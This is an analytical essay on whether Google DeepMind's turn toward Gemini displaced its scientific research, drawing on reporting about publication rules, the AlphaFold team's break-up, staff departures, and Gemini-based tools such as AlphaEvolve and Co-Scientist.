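*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind employees in London were protesting against contract clauses that forbid them to disparage the company, and that dozens joined an internal discussion about it. Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* (2026). The clauses are separate from the publication rules, but both could restrict a researcher who has bad news about Gemini.

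Critics also expect the rules to deter recruits, since researchers build their reputations through papers. The data firm Zeki told Nolan that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The rules can't fully explain the lab's trouble hiring and keeping people, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish far fewer papers and have been hiring researchers away from it.

### What the lab publishes now

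No public count compares Google DeepMind's papers before and after the reported rules. The closest is Strauss and colleagues' dataset, which shows a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind papers between 2023 and 2024 but ends in March 2025, just before the Financial Times story. The fall could mean that the lab was tightening its rules well before anyone reported it, or that people who used to write papers were busy with Gemini.

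The wider field was becoming more open in those years. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. These figures cover only published papers, so they are consistent with academics sharing more while companies submit fewer papers.

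No one has reported in 2026 how the rules work in practice. Nolan described them that August but only restated the 2025 account. It remains unknown how many papers the embargo has delayed, how many the reviewers have rejected, and whether the embargo still lasts six months.

The science is easier to follow because much of it is public. Google DeepMind published the first version of AlphaGenome in Nature in January 2026 and gave academic researchers the code and weights. The free database of protein structures is still online, and academics can still run AlphaFold 3 on their own machines. But biologists outside Isomorphic can only read about how well its newer drug-design engine performs, not use it. They were in roughly the same position in May 2024 with AlphaFold 3's predictions for drug molecules.

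## Whether Gemini displaced the science or became its new method

Some Google DeepMind researchers have a bigger complaint than the limits on what they can publish, which is that the lab no longer wants the kind of science they came to do. Nolan spoke to current and former staff in August 2026 and reported that some saw Gemini as displacing open-ended, long-term research. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," one former engineer said, adding that Google then suddenly asked them to build products.

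Pushmeet Kohli, the research vice-president who founded and leads the lab's AI for Science team, has a different explanation. He told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on grand challenges with concrete goals, and that it "has evolved". His team now also builds Gemini-based systems that help scientists in many fields and may eventually automate parts of their research.

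Both sides accept that people and attention moved to Gemini, but they disagree about whether this was a move away from science. The AlphaFold team is the best test case because so many people have traced what happened to it.

### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team and that most of the original authors had changed jobs inside the company over the previous year. The newspaper relied on its own analysis of job moves and on people familiar with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

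Google DeepMind confirmed the moves. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* lists the destinations as Gemini projects, enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics and Isomorphic Labs. Most of these are still scientific work, but nobody has published how many people went to each.

The clearest case of displacement is Jumper's move early in 2026 to "Code Strike", an internal team trying to improve Google's AI at programming. His colleague Jonas Adler joined too. MIT Technology Review's *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* (2026) points out that this work could also help science, since some research agents depend on writing good code. But Google badly needed to catch up in coding, and would probably have wanted Jumper on that team even if programming had no use in science.

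Jumper announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years, as The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports. Adler and another AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed him.

A lab spokesperson said that many of the reassignments had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times's report that most of them happened within the past year. If the spokesperson is right, the team was already dispersing before the summer of 2025, so Google's coding troubles can't have been the original cause.

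Two outside experts thought the break-up was reasonable. John Moult of the University of Maryland co-founded CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet released, and said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. He told Scientific American that DeepMind chose the problem because success or failure would be clear, and that after succeeding it naturally wanted another mission. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed earlier prediction methods, said she would have done the same, asking, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

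Moult also said that a string of related problems remains unsolved. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will attach to them. DeepMind could have found plenty of protein work for its best protein researchers if it had wanted to. Moult and Marks give a good reason for ending the AlphaFold project, but not for moving Jumper to coding.

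### Two counts of who left

The Financial Times and Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks the careers of technical staff, published very different figures for how many AlphaFold authors have left.

| | Financial Times | Zeki Data |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Authors counted | Full-time Google DeepMind authors of the original AlphaFold papers | 29 named authors of the AlphaFold2 paper |
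| What counts as leaving | Leaving the company entirely | Leaving DeepMind |
| Result | Nearly a quarter | 13, or 45 percent |

One figure covers several papers and the other only one, but the definition of leaving may matter more. The Financial Times listed people who went to Isomorphic Labs separately from those who left. Zeki may have counted them as departures, since Isomorphic is outside the lab. If 7 of the 29 authors had left Alphabet and another 6 had moved to Isomorphic, counting only the first group would give 24 percent and counting both would give 45 percent. Neither organisation has published a list of names, so this is only a possible explanation, but the two figures don't contradict each other.

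Zeki's wider analysis uses public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these workers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's share of these hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

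These are signs that the lab has lost much of its recruiting advantage, but its research and engineering staff has still grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022. The starting ratio may also be unusually high, because Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind that quarter and Zeki may have counted Brain's staff as new arrivals.

The lab was gaining specialists in machine learning for science, which critics might not expect. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems, by contrast, made up 19.2 percent of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6 percent of those who joined, which Zeki calls a net loss.

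The "net loss" is probably only a loss of share. Two people join for each one who leaves, so 100 departures would remove about 19 language model specialists, while 200 arrivals would add about 31. By the same arithmetic, a field that gained share must also have gained people, though Nolan gives no figure for science.

This is good evidence that Google DeepMind has not stopped hiring scientists. But Zeki compares people who join the lab with people who leave, so it would miss a scientist who moved from proteins to Gemini without changing employer. It also classifies people by expertise, so a new recruit it counts as a biology expert may be working on a chatbot.

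Figures for how the lab divides its staff and computing power between science and Gemini would help much more, but none are public. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a long fight for chips between Gemini and Google's cloud business. It estimates that Google is selling more than 20 percent of its chip shipments through 2027 directly to Anthropic, but gives no share for science. Projects that bring in little money would presumably struggle to compete with either side. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) says that the lab still has a large fundamental science team, but that there is a sense that science matters less to the lab than it did just before ChatGPT.

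### Why researchers left

The staff who spoke to Nolan mostly gave reasons for the departures other than no longer being able to do science, so the departures are not strong evidence that Gemini displaced it. Rivals offered more money, and employees wanted shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They were also frustrated that Google's models had fallen behind, and some were exhausted. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

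Others left over Google's military work. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the lab, resigned in June over the contract. Someone who objects to the contract may still be happy with the balance between science and products.

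Zeki found that 25 percent of those who left DeepMind in the past year joined Anthropic, 21 percent joined Meta and 14 percent joined OpenAI. That 60 percent went to companies that are also building general models under commercial pressure, so most of those who left were presumably not looking for a lab like the one DeepMind used to be.

Jumper's move to Anthropic is harder to classify. Kahn, who has interviewed him many times, doubts that money was the main reason and thinks Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. Anthropic had said that it wanted to do more in biology. Kahn's view is an informed guess, because Jumper had not publicly explained his decision when Kahn wrote. If Kahn is right, the move is evidence against Google DeepMind's management of science, but it also supports Kohli's view of the method, because Jumper chose another company built around a general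 model.

David Silver's departure fits the critics' account better. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and spent nearly 13 years at the lab before starting Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company is pursuing reinforcement learning rather than language models trained on human text. Investors put $1.1 billion into its first round, funding a long-term research idea that was no longer at the centre of Google's plans.

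### The science since 2023

The lab has produced a good deal of science since the merger, using both narrow systems and Gemini.

The DNA model AlphaGenome and the hurricane model described in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) are narrow, whereas AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist use Gemini. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) reports AlphaEvolve's results on open mathematical problems, and *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a test of Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis (scarring).

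| System | Kind | One result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | Narrow | Predicted the effects of 9 billion single-letter changes in human DNA |
| Hurricane model | Narrow | Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini-based | On more than 50 open problems, equalled the best known solution in 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent |
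| Co-Scientist | Gemini-based | Two of its three drug suggestions worked in human liver cells, while neither of an expert's two did |

The AlphaGenome figure, from Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), measures the system's coverage, not its accuracy. The hurricane result is the most useful in practice, since an extra day of warning gives people time to leave.

AlphaEvolve is a general method for improving computer programs. A user supplies a problem and a way to score answers. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. The same system can work on both geometry and Google's data centres, which AlphaFold could never do. But it needs a score that a computer can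 calculate, and someone still has to make a promising new catalyst and measure it in a laboratory.

Co-Scientist uses a group of agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In the liver test, Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, drew on long experience to choose two existing drugs, and the system chose three. Two of the system's drugs blocked the scarring and also helped liver cells regenerate. This is impressive, but five drugs are a tiny sample, and drugs that work on cells in a dish may not work in patients.

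### Whether general models are the better tool

Google has made a much stronger claim for general models than Kohli's remark about an evolving strategy. In *Gemini for Science*, the May 2026 announcement of a set of Gemini-based research tools, Kohli and Matias wrote that they believed "a new era of discovery" would come from general agents, not from "narrow, specialized models."

The lab's results in mathematics support them. In 2024 it needed two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later an advanced version of Gemini solved five. Kohli notes that this version incorporated some findings from AlphaProof, so the specialised work was still useful even though the general model had overtaken it.

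OpenAI has since gone further. In May 2026 one of its models disproved an important conjecture, and the company said it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. In October, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. The same month, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. These results suggest that a lab doesn't have to choose between general models and serious mathematics.

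Biology differs from mathematics because a computer can't check whether a drug works the way it can check a proof. *Conjecture Machines* concedes that agents make ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. General agents still depend on specialized systems. No agent could predict how a protein folds without AlphaFold's help, according to *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting*. Google's Science Skills, a bundle of tools for research agents, includes the AlphaFold database and access to AlphaGenome. In October, *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) presented an agent-based workbench that searches for new antimicrobial peptides, small molecules that can kill microbes, and evaluates their structures.

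Gemini has become a new way of doing science, but in biology its agents work by calling narrow models built the old way. If every lab stopped building those models, the agents would soon have no new ones to call. Google DeepMind seems to know this, since it released the AlphaGenome map and then AlphaGenome 2 within six months of announcing that the new era would not come from narrow models.

### Four explanations and their dates

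Competition for Google's revenue best explains why the shift began within months of ChatGPT's release. It also explains Jumper's move to coding, and may explain what kind of science Google now prefers. AlphaFold brought the company prestige but little direct income, and Hassabis's decision to give it away caused friction, according to Scientific American. Google can sell the new tools, such as AlphaEvolve, which BASF has used to optimise its supply chains and Klarna, a payments company, has used on its machine learning models. Kohli is also chief scientist of Google Cloud, which offers these tools to businesses, so he has a commercial interest in the method he recommends.

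Revenue alone doesn't explain why the lab kept making narrow systems for biology and weather, and the lab would have stopped making them if its only goal had been to catch up with OpenAI.

General models improved too late to have caused the merger. Kohli writes that early language models struggled with even basic mathematical reasoning, and the lab still relied on specialised systems for the 2024 Olympiad. Co-Scientist and Gemini's Olympiad success came in 2025. Better general models can therefore explain the strategy Kohli described in 2026 and many of the later reassignments, but Google had a commercial reason to put Gemini first about two years before it had a strong scientific one.

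Researchers finishing their work is a good explanation for why they moved on from AlphaFold, if they finished in 2024. Moult had declared the main problem largely solved in 2020, but the team went on to build AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. Researchers who moved on after that would fit the spokesperson's dates. However, this doesn't explain the changes in the rest of the lab, which had been reorganising around Gemini since 2023.

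Google's ownership meant that DeepMind could not refuse the shift, but it can't by itself have caused it, because DeepMind did its most famous science under Google. Hassabis and Suleyman had once persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's biography. If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have had to negotiate for its help after ChatGPT instead of merging it with Google Brain. The leadership change of August 2026 came after the AlphaFold moves and can't have caused them.

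The dates therefore support the critics' account of the first two years and Kohli's account of much of what came later. Google shifted the lab towards Gemini for commercial reasons, and Gemini then became good enough at research to justify part of that decision.

### Who pays for the science

Google's defenders can reply that its products have always paid for the science. Axios credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's researchers do blue-sky work without worrying much about revenue. OpenAI, by comparison, was projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and testing advertisements. An independent DeepMind would have needed other funding for AlphaFold and might have had to build a chatbot sooner.

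That is a strong argument for having a rich owner but a weaker one for building Gemini. Google's older businesses paid for AlphaFold years before Gemini existed. Gemini helps fund science only if it brings in large profits or protects Google's search business from rivals. The second is plausible, given how Google's managers reacted to ChatGPT.

Dean seems to accept much of Kohli's case for the new method, but left Google to pursue it elsewhere. Dean's company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to Fortune (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Axios reports that Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, the founders might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will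 supply the computing power, so it is still helping to pay for Dean's research.
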